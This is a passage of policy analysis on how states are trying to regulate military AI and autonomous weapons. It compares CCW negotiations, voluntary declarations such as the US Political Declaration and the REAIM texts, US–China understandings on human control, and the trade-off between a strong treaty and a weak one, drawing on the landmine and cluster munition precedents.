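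Campaigners are the clearest advocates of such a move. Human Rights Watch was already proposing in 2022 that supporters of a treaty leave the CCW. After the November conference Løvold wrote that states would have to seek protection from AI weapons elsewhere, and quoted Elke Schwarz, a political theorist in London, who said the outcome "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework". Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) repeats the Guardian's point that the CCW has adopted no new law regulating weapons for 30 years, which helps the campaigners' case. The CCW's one protocol since then, from 2003, mostly covers clearing up explosives after a war.

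Governments have been more careful. Austria was waiting for the November result before deciding whether to seek a new process in the General Assembly, according to Just Security. An outright failure would have freed supporters to leave, but the result was two more years of drafting, which lets any hesitant government say it is too early to give up on the CCW.

The United Kingdom and others have long defended the CCW as the right place for these talks, and Russia wants any new forum on military AI to decide by consensus. Just Security warns that too many overlapping processes would tire delegations and make agreement on binding rules less likely. It also says that the present American administration would almost certainly not take part in a new UN process on military AI, but that many governments would go ahead anyway and let the United States join later.

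The vote to convene a conference would be informative even if no large spender joined, because no government could use Russia's veto to avoid revealing its own position. If France, Germany or China voted yes, that would be much better evidence that it was willing to accept limits than anything it did in November. A no vote would be harder to interpret, since a government might want limits but think a treaty without Russia and the United States pointless.

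### Voluntary declarations

The United States once led the effort to get governments to sign voluntary rules. It presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. By the end of 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed it, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China, Russia or India.

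Governments that endorse the declaration agree that senior officials should oversee military AI whose failure would have serious consequences, that lawyers should review new capabilities, and that engineers should test them for clearly defined uses. They also agree that users should understand a system's limits and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer without checking it, and that armies should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also included a provision for states to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the revised version does not.

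The declaration applies to all military AI, including the targeting software that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover. But it creates no legal duty, requires no reports and has no inspectors. After an attack like the one on the school in Minab, another government could ask whether the officers involved had been trained to question the software, but the United States would not have to answer.

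Most of these measures resembled existing Pentagon policy, so the United States gave up little by endorsing them or by later losing interest. Just Security reports that Washington has suspended its work on the declaration. It could do so without anyone's consent and without notice, whereas a member of the landmine treaty must give six months' notice to withdraw.

The Dutch-led summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, have each produced a voluntary text.

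| Summit | Text | States endorsing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to action | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

The text from The Hague mostly called for discussion and responsible use. The A Coruña text listed about 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and rigorous testing. It also encouraged states to share information about how they supervise military AI, but only where national security allowed.

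The number may have fallen from 61 to 35 because governments endorse a text less readily as it becomes more specific. Tension between Washington and its European allies probably mattered too, since delegates in A Coruña said it had made some countries hesitate. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. Since the text is not legally binding, his explanation suggests that some governments feared it would be the first step towards real limits, or would give critics a standard to quote against them.

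The American refusal in A Coruña is more informative than an American vote against a UN resolution because the summits are not UN meetings, so hostility to the UN cannot explain the refusal. Just Security notes that the United States has not rejected REAIM as firmly as it has rejected a UN role in AI. The next summit, in Nairobi in April 2027, will therefore be a fair test of what the administration would accept from a forum it has not ruled out.

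### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China account for about 45 per cent of the world's military spending and for most of the largest AI models. A rule that both followed would affect more military AI than any text from A Coruña or Geneva that they rejected.

The United States and China have agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments affirmed this in the summaries they published after Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The two leaders also called for care and responsibility in developing military AI.

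The United States and China gave up little in Lima by affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, since no leader wants to hand that decision to a computer. Their statement also does not cover software that might warn a president of an attack or recommend a response, where many experts see the greater danger. It was valuable because China had now affirmed the principle publicly together with its main rival, and the two governments' readouts matched. A year later, the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, although the principle was close to the one it had affirmed in Lima.

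The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 do not match so well.

| Source | What it records about AI | Does it mention military use? |
|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese readouts, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; prudent and responsible development of military AI | Yes |
| Chinese readout, 19 November 2026 | Xi said the two countries should coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control | No |
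| US Treasury Secretary on CNBC, 20 November 2026 | Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions | Yes |

The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure human control, but does not say that Trump agreed. It does record an agreement on an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The claim of a military agreement comes from a television interview that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave after returning to Washington.

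Bessent also gave two versions of what the presidents had agreed, both quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and the second was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version would forbid almost nothing that any army now plans to do. If a general ordered an offensive using 5,000 drones that choose their own targets, the first version would require a person to take part in each drone's decision to attack, while the second would require only the general's order.

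Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. China's silence does not prove Bessent wrong, because governments choose what to put in their readouts. Beijing may have left out the military part to avoid committing itself, or Bessent may have described a friendly exchange as an agreement. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If both governments' readouts of that meeting mention military decisions in the same words, Bessent's account will be much more believable.

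EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI at the same gathering in Shenzhen. This can be consistent with an understanding between two presidents, since each can decide what the understanding means. On the day Bessent spoke, American diplomats in Geneva were still resisting a mandate to negotiate. As in its dispute with Anthropic, the administration seemed to object less to human involvement than to letting outsiders enforce it. The administration had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips that Monday, so it was also trying to limit Chinese capability without China's agreement.

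*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States and China reached two agreements when Xi visited the White House in September 2026. They agreed to start a dialogue on what they called "super intelligence", which would meet by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Officers could use the channel to explain a software fault before the other side retaliated, but it would not limit any weapons. A state unwilling to accept limits would give up very little by agreeing to the channel, so the agreement is weak evidence that either side would accept them.

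Russia could in theory join such arrangements. EUalive's *The Shenzhen “Peace Declaration” has nothing to say about Ukraine* (2026) reports that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents held their first three-way meeting in 2026. Their countries account for just over half of the world's military spending. But the declaration does not address the war in Ukraine, the largest in Europe, which suggests that the three governments might agree to little in a text on weapons they are using.

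### The routes compared

| Route | Who would probably join | How binding it is | Does it reach the largest programmes? | What joining would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty adopted by majority | Many small and medium states, perhaps some large European ones | Law for members, who can leave | Not directly | A good deal, as no veto protects a reluctant state |
| Voluntary declaration | Mainly European states and American allies | Not legally binding | On paper, if the United States and China sign | Little |
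| US–China understanding | Two states | A political promise, unless they write a treaty | Yes, if the wording covers them | Little, until both publish the same specific terms |
| CCW instrument by 2028 | Possibly all large spenders | Still undecided | Only as far as the most reluctant state allows | Depends on the limits that survive |

Governments can use several of these routes at once, and the weaker ones may help the stronger. Definitions from a REAIM text could save treaty negotiators some time, and an understanding between Washington and Beijing could make their allies less afraid of joining a treaty. The routes can also hinder each other. A government that has endorsed 20 principles can cite them when campaigners ask why it opposes a treaty, and officials who spend a month preparing for Nairobi have less time for Geneva.

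### Strong without them, or weak with them

Two agreements cover landmines, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The 1997 ban is strong, but the largest military powers have not joined it. The United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea have all joined the weaker CCW protocol of 1996. It lets armies keep anti-personnel mines if metal detectors can find them, and it requires mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery to self-destruct after a time. China has said it destroyed several hundred thousand old mines that did not meet these standards.

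The ban led its members to destroy tens of millions of stockpiled mines and probably influenced American policy for years. The CCW's landmine protocol covered the countries with the largest stocks but required much less of them, and it did not stop Russia from mining large parts of Ukraine. Scharre and Lamberth's harsh verdict on the protocol seems deserved if it is judged by its effect in war. The ban has the better record overall, although much of its success came in countries that were not at war.

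The first argument for a strong treaty on autonomous weapons, even if the large spenders do not join, is that a clear rule could stop many other countries from starting to develop them. Attack drones are getting cheaper, and most of the countries that will be able to make them in ten years have no large programme to protect today. The treaty would also give judges and defence ministries a specific rule to apply, and outsiders could join later, as China joined the Arms Trade Treaty. Small states would no longer be limited to wording that Russia accepts.

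Supporters of a weak treaty that includes the large spenders answer that a stronger treaty without them would restrict the wrong states. Russia, Israel and the United States have all used AI in recent wars, and a treaty that they ignore would protect nobody from their weapons. Requiring those three to keep records of attacks would be more useful than a complete ban that applied only to states such as Panama. The members most exposed to attack could also want to leave such a ban, as Finland and Poland left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

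Invented numbers can illustrate where the two sides differ. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year that a strict rule would forbid. A strong treaty prevents 90 per cent of those its members would have carried out and, through its effect on reputation, 5 per cent of the rest. A weak treaty that every state joins prevents 15 per cent of all attacks, or 150. If the strong treaty's members would have carried out 400 of the attacks, it prevents 390, far more than the weak treaty. If they would have carried out only 50, it prevents about 93, fewer than the weak treaty. The two treaties prevent the same number when the strong treaty's members would have carried out about 118.

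Excluding Ukraine, the likely members' share may well be below that level now, because the main opponents of a treaty have been doing much of the fighting with such weapons. That share will probably rise as the technology spreads. The case for a strong treaty therefore depends more on the wars of the 2030s than on those of 2026, and a government that cares mostly about current wars has reason to prefer a weak treaty that includes Russia. But the calculation favors the weak treaty by assuming that the large spenders would sign and obey it. In November, Russia rejected even a mandate that committed nobody to a treaty.

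Governments have had to make this choice before. In 2011, three years after the Dublin conference, the United States, Russia, China and other powers outside the cluster munitions ban supported a CCW protocol that would have outlawed cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. American officials said it would have covered a large part of their own stock. About 50 states, including Austria, Mexico and Norway, rejected it because it would have given legal approval to weapons they had just banned. It is hard to say whether they were right, because their refusal protected the ban's clear rule but also left the old American weapons legal.

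The same episode suggests that a treaty outside the CCW can improve what large military powers offer inside it. In November 2006 the United States opposed opening CCW negotiations on cluster munitions. Norway began its separate process in February 2007, and by June the United States supported negotiations in the CCW. It may mainly have wanted to draw governments away from Norway's stricter text, but it still offered more than it had seven months earlier.
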